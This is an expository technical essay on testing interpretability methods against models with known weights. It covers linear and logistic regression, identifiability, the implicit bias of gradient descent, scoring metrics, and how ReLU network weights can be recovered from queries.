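# Testing interpretability methods on models whose weights are known

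## What it means to know a model's weights and to recover them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training rather than by hand. A modern language model has billions of them, and nobody can read them the way one reads a program. Some interpretability methods return an estimate of the parameters, or a description of the rule they carry out, but these answers are hard to check. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation of a network's parts from a merely plausible one. One check they list is to run a method on a toy network whose weights somebody set by hand, so that its output can be compared with a known right answer.

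A known-parameter model is one whose parameters the tester can state exactly. A testbed consists of such a model, its data and a scoring rule. The ground truth is the answer that the tester scores against. The simplest known-parameter model is linear.

### A model with two weights

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. In f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are the features, and 3 and −2 are their weights. Most linear models also add a constant, called the bias, which is zero here. If x₁ goes up by one, the output goes up by 3, whatever the starting values of x₁ and x₂. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) describes this as a one-to-one match between parameters and inputs, in which each weight belongs to one feature and equals the slope of the output along that feature.

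Logistic regression is the version for yes-or-no questions. It computes the same weighted sum, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert it into a probability. With the weights 3 and −2, the input (1, 1) gives a sum of 1 and a probability of about 0.73 for "yes", while (1, 2) gives a sum of −1 and a probability of about 0.27.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find weights from data. It starts from arbitrary weights and measures how wrong the predictions are (the loss, for instance the average squared error). It then works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Suppose the data come from f, the two features are independent with mean zero and variance one, and both weights start at zero. If the step size, or learning rate, is set so that each step closes on average a tenth of the remaining gap to f's weights, the weights go to (0.3, −0.2),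 then (0.57, −0.38). They are near (1.95, −1.30) after ten steps and (2.98, −1.99) after fifty.

Neural networks are built from the same weighted sums. Each layer computes many of them at once and passes the results to the next layer. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so stacking layers adds nothing unless a nonlinearity separates them. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU follows f, the input (1, 2) gives 0 instead of −1, and raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 still gives 0. The weight on x₁ is still 3, but it can't be recovered from the outputs near that input. Hechtlinger notes that a neural network has far more parameters than inputs, and that the relation between an input and any particular set of parameters is often intractable.

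### Three things that "the true weights" can mean

The term "true weights" can refer to at least two sets of weights, though people who test interpretability methods often speak as though there were only one. A third quantity is easily mistaken for a weight.

The generating weights are those of the rule that produced the training data, and the learned weights are those the model has after training. For example, *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, generates 1,000 training examples from the weights 2 and −3.4 and a bias of 4.2, with a little random noise, and then fits a linear model by gradient descent. After ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.03, the learned weights and bias are all within 0.001 of the generating values. At a learning rate of 0.003, the loss after ten passes is still between 2 and 3, when it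 should be 0.00005. By the chapter's formula, about 38% of the original error in each parameter remains, which would put the weights near 1.2 and −2.1.

An interpretability method that returns 2 and −3.4 for this half-trained model describes the data correctly but not the model. The correct answer is 1.2 and −2.1, but a tester who scores methods against the generating weights will mark that answer as a failure.

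Dive into Deep Learning also describes a programming mistake that is harder to notice than unfinished training. If the predictions and labels have mismatched shapes, the software raises no error and compares every prediction with every label, and training drives both weights to zero. The loss still falls smoothly, from about 16.6 to about 7.8, so the chapter concludes that a falling loss is weak evidence that the code is right. A tester therefore needs to read the learned weights from the model rather than assume they match the weights used to generate the data.

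The two sets of weights can also differ when training works perfectly. In *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) imagine data with features A, B, C and D in which the labels depend only on A and B. If C and D are correlated with A and B, a model may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D would then be correct about the model, but a tester who judged it by how the labels were generated would call it wrong. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues generate synthetic data with independent features.

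The third quantity is the importance of a feature in the data, meaning how much the feature has to do with the outcome. The small model can show all three quantities at once. Suppose the data come from 3x₁ − 2x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁, so every label equals x₁. Because the two features are identical, gradient descent that starts from zero moves both weights by the same amount at every step. The learned weights end at ½ and ½, while the generating weights are 3 and −2. The generating weights are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this data would reveal them, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well.

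In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) analyse feature importance in the function ½x₁ + ½x₂ with x₁ = x₂. Once either feature is known, the other adds no information about the outcome, so by one standard statistical definition neither is important. Yet the function depends on both, since changing x₁ alone from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. They advise judging a method against the notion of relevance it is meant to capture, because there are several such notions and they agree only under particular conditions.

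Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on who needs it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to, with a biologist, who cares about the genes and hardly at all about the model. They also trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index, and explained it with two versions of Shapley values, a game-theory technique that divides a prediction among the features. One version gave body mass index no importance, while the other gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use. The second result is wrong about the model's weights, since a feature that is not in the model has no weight, but it is defensible as a statement about the data. Conversely, a model may need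 a large weight on a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but cancels noise in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates this.

A tester who fits a linear model by gradient descent knows the learned weights exactly, because there are only a few of them and each has a plain meaning. The tester knows the generating weights only if they made the data. To infer a feature's importance from the weights, the tester also needs a definition of importance and some knowledge of how the features vary together. The learned weights are the ground truth for a method that is supposed to recover a model's weights.

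### What a method gets to look at

Interpretability methods differ in how much of the model they have access to, and this changes what counts as an achievement on a testbed.

Some methods use only the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs on chosen or observed inputs. The crudest takes two queries per weight for f. The output is 7 at (5, 4) and 10 at (6, 4), so the weight on x₁ is 3. Hechtlinger describes the same method for estimating slopes in any kind of model, but with a small step instead of a whole unit.

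Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, needed a more elaborate method because they studied language models making choices. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between pairs of options, such as two condos, on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with five randomly drawn weights for things like floor area and ceiling height. They then had each model make 50 new choices per person and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The regression's coefficients are recovered weights, an estimate of what the model had learned. They correlated with the generating weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues call these coefficients the learned weights, which is reasonable shorthand, but nobody can check them by reading five condo weights directly from GPT-4o, as one could with a linear model.

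Other methods also use the weights themselves or the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, applied to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The technique splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pieces so that the network needs only a few of them on any given input, and so that its output stays about the same when the others are removed, even if an adversary picks which ones to remove and by how much. The hope is that these pieces correspond to the network's mechanisms, the parts of its computation that each do one job.

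The function f is an odd test of a method like that, because the method is given the 3 and the −2 and only has to find how they divide into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues report that methods of this family can identify known mechanisms in toy models, and they add in a footnote that one first has to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks that are not toy models.

Attribution methods fall in between. They give each input feature a score for its part in an output. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's predictions, while others, such as Integrated Gradients, need its gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. The gradient of the linear model f is (3, −2) at every input, so a method with access to gradients has been given the weights.

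### Scoring the answer

Suppose that f also takes two features, x₃ and x₄, that it ignores, so its weights are 3, −2, 0, 0. I add these features because some of the scores mean little with only two weights. For example, the correlation between two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1 if the numbers within each pair differ. Here are five possible answers from an interpretability method, with the scores they would get.

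| Recovered weights | Mean error per weight | Cosine similarity | Correlation | Correct ranking by size | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9, −2.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.999 | yes | 0.67 |
| 1.5, −1, 0, 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 3, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.90 | yes | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.40 | yes | 1 |
| 4, −1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 | no | 0.67 |

The simplest and strictest score is error per weight, the distance between each recovered weight and the learned one. It is zero only when every weight is recovered exactly. Dive into Deep Learning uses this score to check its fitted model.

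Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The arrows' lengths don't affect the score, so halving every weight still gives 1. The interrupted training run from earlier, with weights of about 1.95 and −1.30, would also have a cosine similarity of 1 with the generating weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that in deeper networks, reordering or rescaling the weights can also lower the similarity without changing the network's function.

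Correlation, which Plunkett and colleagues use, is looser still. It subtracts each list's average first, so adding 1 to every weight, as in the last row, doesn't change it. Testers sometimes want a measure that ignores overall scale. If a method can observe only which of two options a model picks, and the model always picks the one with the higher total, then doubling every weight changes none of the choices, and it would be unfair to mark the method down for missing the scale. But a correlation of 1 then shows only that the differences between weights are in the right proportions, and people will be tempted to conclude that the method recovered the weights themselves.

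Rank agreement ignores the sizes of the weights and measures only whether the features are in the right order of importance. Its variants include the share of top features in the correct position and the share of feature pairs in the correct order. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how little these scores constrain an explanation. For a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive numbers, the first larger, gets the same scores. The scores would also be the same if the model's weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature is almost irrelevant in one of those models and counts for nearly as much as the first in the other. For f, an answer of 300 and −0.001 would rank the features perfectly and even get the signs right.

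F1 is coarser still and measures only whether the method named the right features. It combines precision, the share of named features that the model really uses, with recall, the share of used features that the method named, and it reaches 1 only when both do. *AttributionLab* (2023) applies it to images, scoring each attribution method against designed masks that serve as the ground truth. Any F1 score depends on a choice of what counts as a named feature. The table counts any non-zero weight, so the first answer, easily the best of the five, shares the lowest F1 because it gives weights of size 0.1 to two features the model doesn't use. Ignoring weights smaller than 0.5 would raise its score to 1 and lower the third answer's to 0.67, because x₂ would then count as missed.

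Before applying any of these scores, the tester has to decide what the method should return. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives two natural attributions for a linear model: the weight itself, or the weight times the input value. For weights 3 and −2 and the input (1, 10), the first gives 3 and −2 and the second gives 3 and −20, so the two features swap ranks by magnitude. A method that correctly returns the second will seem wrong to a tester who expected the first.

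### The question a test has to answer

Suppose a tester reads the learned weights off a linear model, chooses a score that suits the method, and the method returns those weights, 3 and −2. The tester already knew the weights, and runs the test to learn how the method would do on a deep network, which has a nonlinearity after each layer, too many weights to read, and no answer key. Sharkey and colleagues worry that a field limited to toy models will reward methods that don't carry over to the systems people care about. A failure on the linear model also needs interpreting, since the method may be unsound or may rely on structure that a linear model lacks. This leaves the question of what a pass or a failure on a linear model shows about the method on a deep network.

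## What can be proved about recovering a linear model's weights

How hard it is to recover a linear model's weights depends mostly on which inputs a method has access to and what kind of output the model returns. We can determine the difficulty with algebra and a little calculus, and it helps to do this before asking what success on a linear model implies about deep networks.

### Solving for the weights

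Adding a bias of 1 to the earlier model gives f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. Someone who knows only that the model is linear has three unknowns to find, w₁, w₂ and b. Each query supplies one equation, and queries at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to find all three. The output at (0, 0) is 1, so b = 1. The output at (1, 0) is 4, so w₁ = 4 − 1 = 3. The output at (0, 1) is −1, so w₂ = −1 − 1 = −2.

A linear model with d features and a bias has d + 1 unknowns, so recovering them takes at least d + 1 queries. That many is enough if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. For example, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on one line and give the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The third output follows from the first two, and with a bias of 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit all three.

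Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this algebra to copy models that companies such as Amazon hosted online, where customers could buy predictions but couldn't see the weights. Logistic regression returns a probability p, and inverting its S-shaped curve gives the weighted sum, ln(p/(1 − p)), so each probability again gives one linear equation. For example, a probability of 0.731 means a sum of 1. On their test data sets, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one in a billion. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the original model was trained on.

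In experiments on logistic models with several classes, however, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities to two or three decimals weakened the attack, while rounding to four or five had no effect. Rounding can make the sum impossible to recover. A sum of 8 gives a probability of about 0.9997, which becomes 1.000 at three decimals, and ln(p/(1 − p)) is infinite when p is 1.

Solving a few simultaneous equations is enough to recover a linear model's weights from its exact outputs at chosen inputs. An interpretability method's failure on this task would therefore be much more informative than its success.

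### Noisy outputs

Suppose that each output of f has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate of w₁ is the difference between two outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the tester replaces the query at (1, 0) with one at (10, 0) and divides the difference by 10, the standard deviation falls to about 0.014. This requires the slope to be the same everywhere.

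When there are more queries than unknowns, usually no weights fit all the noisy outputs exactly. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. Write the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as y = Xw + ε, where w holds the model's weights and ε the noise. (A column of ones in X takes care of the bias.) The least-squares estimate is ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and substituting for y gives

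ŵ − w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The error in the recovered weights is therefore the noise multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the error is normal too, with mean zero and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The diagonal of this covariance matrix gives the variance of each weight's error.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives the expected squared error of the predictions on new inputs, excluding the noise in the new outputs. For normally distributed inputs and n > d + 1, it is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With d = 2 features, n = 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of σ = 1, the error is 2/97, or about 0.02. If the features are independent with variance one, this is also the expected total squared error of the two weights, so each weight is typically off by about 0.1.

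### Correlated inputs

A tester who chooses the inputs can keep the features independent. A method that works from observed behaviour has to take the inputs as they come, and real features tend to move together. For two features with variance one and correlation ρ, the variance of each weight's error is roughly

σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)).

Statisticians call the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor. With σ = 1 and 100 observations, the typical error per weight is 0.10 when ρ = 0, 0.23 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.71 when ρ = 0.99. Reducing the error to 0.10 when ρ = 0.99 would take about fifty times as many observations.

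Nearly all of that error is in how the total weight is split between the two features. At ρ = 0.99, the typical error is only 0.1 for the sum of the weights but 1.4 for their difference. From 100 noisy outputs of 3x₁ − 2x₂, a method could establish that the weights add up to about 1, but it could easily return 2.3 and −1.3 instead of 3 and −2.

Correlation between the inputs doesn't change the expected prediction error, provided new inputs are correlated in the same way as the old ones. The formula σ²d/(n − d − 1) doesn't depend on ρ, so the error is 0.02 at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.99. I find this the most useful warning in the linear theory, because people naturally take accurate predictions as a sign that the weights are right.

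### Many perfect fits

At a correlation of exactly 1, XᵀX has no inverse, and the data don't determine the weights even without noise. Suppose x₂ = x₁ throughout training, as in the earlier example with identical features, but the target is now 2x₁. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly.

Gradient descent again changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the gradient at an input (a, a) is a multiple of (a, a), so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Starting from (0, 0), training splits the total evenly, as before, and ends at (1, 1). Starting from (1, −1), where the difference is 2, it ends at (2, 0). The two trained models agree on every training input, but on (1, 0), which never occurs in training, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. A method limited to inputs like those in training therefore can't distinguish the models, though a single query at (1, 0) would.

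Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general rule that when many weight settings fit the data perfectly, gradient descent on squared error converges to the one closest to its starting point. This is because each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights can only move by such sums. Gradient descent can reach exactly one perfect fit this way. Any other perfect fit differs from it by a vector at right angles to every training input, since otherwise the two would give different predictions on some training input. By Pythagoras's theorem, the other fit is therefore further from the starting point.

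If training starts at zero, the fit closest to the starting point is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves the same for noisy data, with "least-squares fit" in place of "perfect fit". When no feature is a weighted sum of the others, there is only one least-squares fit, so the starting point does not matter.

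Adding a small penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, also makes the result independent of the starting weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent then ends close to the minimum-norm solution wherever it starts. If x₁ has variance one and the loss includes 0.01 times the sum of squared weights, both weights in the example end at about 0.995, even when they start at (1, −1).

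Gunasekar and colleagues show that the final weights from ordinary gradient descent don't depend on the step size or on whether each step uses a random subset of the data, as long as training converges to a perfect fit. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, doesn't change the final weights either if training starts at zero. Other optimisers can end at different weights. One of their examples has a single training input, (1, 2), with target 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), and from (1, 1) it ends at (0.6, 0.2). A version of mirror descent that multiplies the weights by a factor at each step, instead of adding to them, goes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.25). All three models fit the training data exactly, but the second feature has the larger weight in the first model and the smaller weight in the other two.

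### Training that stops early

Even when only one set of weights fits best, gradient descent may not have reached it yet. Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. With half the average squared error as the loss and a step size η, the update, as *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) writes it out, is

wₜ₊₁ = (I − ηΣ̂)wₜ + ηXᵀy/n.

Call the least-squares solution w\*. It satisfies Σ̂w\* = Xᵀy/n, so subtracting w\* from both sides leaves

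wₜ₊₁ − w\* = (I − ηΣ̂)(wₜ − w\*).

An eigenvector of Σ̂ is a direction that Σ̂ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretch. Here λ is also the variance of the data along that direction, if the features have mean zero. Each step multiplies the remaining gap along the eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. Starting from zero, after t steps the weights have covered

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of the distance. With η = 0.1 and t = 100, that is 99.997% for λ = 1 and about 9.5% for λ = 0.01. To cover 99% takes 44 steps in the first case and about 4,600 in the second.

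Small eigenvalues are common. They occur when a feature barely varies or when two features are nearly copies of each other. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 for the direction in which both weights increase together and 0.01 for the direction in which one increases as the other decreases. If 3x₁ − 2x₂ generates the labels for such data, without noise, the learned weights after 100 steps are about 0.74 and 0.26. Their sum is correct, at 1, but their difference is 0.48 instead of 5. The second weight has the wrong sign, but the model still accounts for 91% of the variance in the labels.

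In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) study the same process with infinitely small steps. The share covered becomes 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the step size times the number of steps. They compare this to ridge regression with a penalty of 1/τ, which covers λ/(λ + 1/τ) of the distance. For τ = 10 and λ = 0.01, the two shares are 9.5% and 9.1%. They also prove that if the step size is small enough, the weights after each step of ordinary gradient descent from zero exactly solve a least-squares problem with a penalty. This penalty is heaviest on the directions in which the data vary least.

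When labels are noisy, stopping training early can reduce the error in the recovered weights. Ali and colleagues show that the expected squared error along each direction has two parts. One comes from the remaining distance to the generating weights and shrinks with training, while the other comes from the noise the model has fitted and grows. With 100 examples, σ = 1 and the same correlation of 0.99, training to the end leaves an expected squared error of 1 in the slow direction, both for generating weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and for weights of 3 and −2. Stopping at τ = 10 leaves about 0.03 in the first case and about 10 in the second. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on the generating weights, which are unknown outside a testbed.

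### When only choices are visible

Some models return only a decision, not a number. Suppose f returns "yes" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is above zero and "no" otherwise. As with the earlier choices between two options, doubling every weight (and here the bias) changes none of the outputs, so the scale cannot be recovered from them.

The ratios survive. Hold x₂ at 1 and vary x₁, and the answer switches at x₁ = 1/3. Hold x₂ at 2, and it switches at x₁ = 1. A tester can find each switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and twenty queries narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width. At a switching point the weighted sum is zero, which gives two equations:

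w₁/3 + w₂ + b = 0 and w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0.

Their solution is w₂ = −⅔w₁ and b = ⅓w₁, which is the right model up to a common factor. The side on which the answer is "yes" determines the sign of that factor. Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack of this kind, devised by Lowd and Meek, on their logistic regressions. It took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as the attack that used probabilities.

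Engineers who reconstruct signals from one-bit measurements have a remedy for the same problem with scale. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) proves that adding known, non-zero offsets to the weighted sum before taking its sign makes it possible to estimate the overall size of the weights, given enough random measurements and a rough upper limit on that size. For instance, with an offset of −5, the sum 3x₁ − 2x₂ is negative at the input (1, 0), but doubling the weights makes it positive. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) calls the technique dithering. It is easy to apply in a testbed, where the tester can alter the weighted sum, but not possible on a closed model that accepts only the features. The model's own bias can't serve as the offset, because it is unknown and scales with the weights.

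Random choices restore some of the information. In a logistic model with no bias, weights of 3 and −2 give a 73% chance of "yes" at (1, 1), while 6 and −4 give 88%, so enough repeated choices would tell them apart. But if the weights are meant to represent a person's preferences, how consistently the person acts on them is also unknown. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* represents this consistency as a number μ that multiplies every weight, and notes that the data identify only the products. Someone with weights of 3 and −2 and μ = 2 has the same choice probabilities as someone with weights of 6 and −4 and μ = 1.

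### Choices that fit too well

Perfectly consistent choices are the worst case for logistic regression, because no finite weights minimise the loss. If a set of weights predicts every choice correctly, doubling them raises the probability the model gives to each correct answer, which lowers the loss. For a choice where the weighted sum favours the correct answer by 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling the weights lowers it to 0.13, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.02. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, but it never reaches zero.

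Data like this are called separable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate a classical theorem that logistic regression has a finite best fit exactly when the data overlap, meaning that every possible set of weights gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. A linear model that always picks the option with the higher total produces separable choices, no matter how many a tester collects. Noisy choices can also be separable if there are many features. For large data sets with normally distributed features and evenly split labels unrelated to the features, Candès and Sur put the threshold for separability at one feature for every two examples. The threshold falls as the relationship between features and labels gets stronger.

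Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent trains a linear model without a bias on separable data, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. The limit is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples. This happens because the loss falls off exponentially with confidence, so eventually only the examples nearest the line contribute noticeably to the gradient. The result holds for any starting point and any small enough step size. The weights grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling them means about squaring the number of steps. The direction also converges very slowly, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

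Their illustration includes the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), labelled "yes", and their mirror images through the origin, labelled "no". The maximum-margin direction for these four points gives both features equal weight. But the rule 4x₁ − x₂ would have produced the same four labels. If that were the true rule, gradient descent would still head towards equal weights and give the second feature the wrong sign. More choices over more varied inputs would rule out one of the two directions, but they would never determine the scale of the weights.

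The result again depends on the optimiser. When Soudry and colleagues multiplied the second feature by 20 and trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the weights did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that statistical programs can also give considerably different estimates from the same separated data, because they use different stopping rules. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* recommends Firth's penalty, which always gives finite coefficients. When choices are perfectly consistent, though, the penalty and the sample determine the size of those coefficients, because the rule behind the choices has no scale to recover.

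Stopping early can help when the labels are random and a true scale exists. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study models with at least as many features as examples. They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, gradient descent gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the data grow, while running it to convergence gives far too confident predictions. However, their stopping time depends on the true weights. The share of wrong answers doesn't indicate the scale, because it stays the same when all the weights double.

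### Conditions for a single right answer

Linear models are attractive testbeds because any two that agree on d + 1 well-chosen inputs agree everywhere and have the same weights. A tester who reads the learned weights from the model therefore always has a unique right answer, whatever happened in training. A method has a fair chance of finding these weights from behaviour if it is given numerical outputs or probabilities, on inputs that vary in every direction, with noise that is small compared with that variation. If it is given only yes-or-no answers, the tester should accept any positive multiple of the weights.

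Using the generating weights as the answer key requires further conditions. For squared error, Σ̂ must have no zero eigenvalues, the noise variance must be small relative to n times the smallest eigenvalue, and any penalty on the weights must be negligible. Training must also run long enough to fit the slowest direction, which takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps to get 99% of the way. For logistic regression, the labels must be random in the way the model assumes, and the classes must overlap.

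If some eigenvalue is zero, the tester can still predict the learned weights, but needs to know the optimiser, the starting point and any penalty as well as the training data.

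## What can no longer be proved once a model has depth or nonlinearity

A linear model's outputs determine its weights, but this stops being true once the model has a second layer, even a linear one. A nonlinearity removes some of this ambiguity but creates other problems.

### Two linear layers

The smallest deep model multiplies a single input by a and then by b, so f(x) = b·a·x. The pairs (a, b) = (2, 3), (1, 6), (−2, −3) and (100, 0.06) all give 6x. The model's behaviour determines only the product of the two weights. No query can identify the individual weights, whereas one query at an unusual input could resolve the ambiguity caused by correlated inputs.

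Knowing how training began can restore what behaviour doesn't show. Suppose that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, which is called gradient flow. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. By the chain rule, the slope along a is gb and the slope along b is ga, so the weights move according to

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

The rate of change of a² is 2a·da/dt = −2gab, and b² changes at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant throughout training, whatever the data.

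If training starts at (0, √5), then a² − b² stays at −5 throughout. If the data come from 6x, training ends with ab = 6, and only (2, 3) and (−2, −3) satisfy both equations. Since b² = a² + 5 is never zero, b starts positive and can't change sign, so training must end at (2, 3). By the same reasoning, a run that starts at (0, √35) ends at (1, 6). Someone who knows the starting weights and the final function can therefore work out the final weights without reading them.

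The conservation law holds only approximately for ordinary gradient descent, because each step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². With the loss ½(ab − 6)² and η = 0.01, the first run ends near (2.01, 2.98). A penalty on large weights changes a² − b² more. If the penalty shrinks each weight at a rate λ, a² − b² decays as exp(−2λt), and a and b end up equal in size whatever their starting values.

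In wider networks, even the exact conservation law doesn't determine every weight. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ through a hidden layer of two linear units, with a two-by-two matrix A followed by a row of two weights B. The model's behaviour determines only the product BA = (3, −2), which stays the same if A is replaced with MA and B with BM⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M. Gradient flow conserves the matrix AAᵀ − BᵀB, which gives three independent equations. Together with the two entries of BA, that makes five equations for six unknowns, so a tester would have to rerun the training to find all six.

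A tester can still read the six weights off the model, so the ground truth is as exact as before. But it is no longer fair to mark down a behavioural method for returning a different A and B with the same product, because both pairs produce the same behaviour.

### Adding a ReLU

Now consider a network with two hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU:

N(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁).

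When x₁ is positive and larger than x₂, both neurons are active and N(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The two queries used earlier to find the weight 3, at (5, 4) and (6, 4), return 7 and 10 here as well. The slopes are different elsewhere. The output is x₁ when 0 < x₁ < x₂, 2x₁ − 2x₂ when x₂ < x₁ < 0, and zero in the remaining region.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes two kinds of change that never affect what such a network computes. One is to reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their weights. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). For example, ½·ReLU(4x₁ − 4x₂) + ReLU(x₁) is the same function as N. A behavioural method can therefore, at best, recover a ReLU network's weights up to reordering and positive rescaling.

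Behaviour still determines far more about these weights than about those of the two linear layers. Rescaling by a negative c no longer preserves the function, and neither does mixing the neurons with an arbitrary matrix M. N has nine parameters, counting the biases, which are all zero here. Rescaling leaves one number free for each hidden neuron, so behaviour fixes seven. Without the ReLUs, it would fix only three, two slopes and a constant. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two, the maximum number of independent ways a ReLU network's function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A deep linear network is therefore a harder target for weight recovery than a ReLU network of the same size.

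### Reconstructing a network from its outputs

A ReLU network's weights can be recovered from the kinks in its output. Along any straight path through the input space, the output is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. For N, the switching points form the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 0. The equation of the first line gives the first neuron's incoming weights, 1 and −1, up to a common factor. Crossing that line changes the gradient by (2, −2), which is the neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming weights.

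In deeper networks, the boundary where a later neuron switches on or off bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, because the earlier neuron starts or stops contributing to the later neuron's input there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two. Rolnick and Körding prove that this is enough to recover, from queries alone, the number of neurons in each layer and all the weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling of the neurons. The result may fail for a set of networks with zero volume in parameter space. The proof also assumes that the network computes different linear functions on the two sides of every boundary, and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere.

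Many networks break the second assumption. If a later neuron is always off when an earlier one is on, small changes to the weight between them don't affect the output. No behavioural method could recover that weight, though a tester could read it from the network and use it as ground truth.

Grillo and Montúfar argue that the theorem also proves somewhat less than it seems to. It shows that the weights are unique among networks that satisfy the assumptions, which leaves open whether some other network computes the same function. It can also leave the signs of the weights into the last hidden layer undetermined. Three neurons are enough to show how this happens:

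ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The two sides are equal because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the three weighted sums on the left add up to zero. Every incoming weight has the opposite sign on the right, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other.

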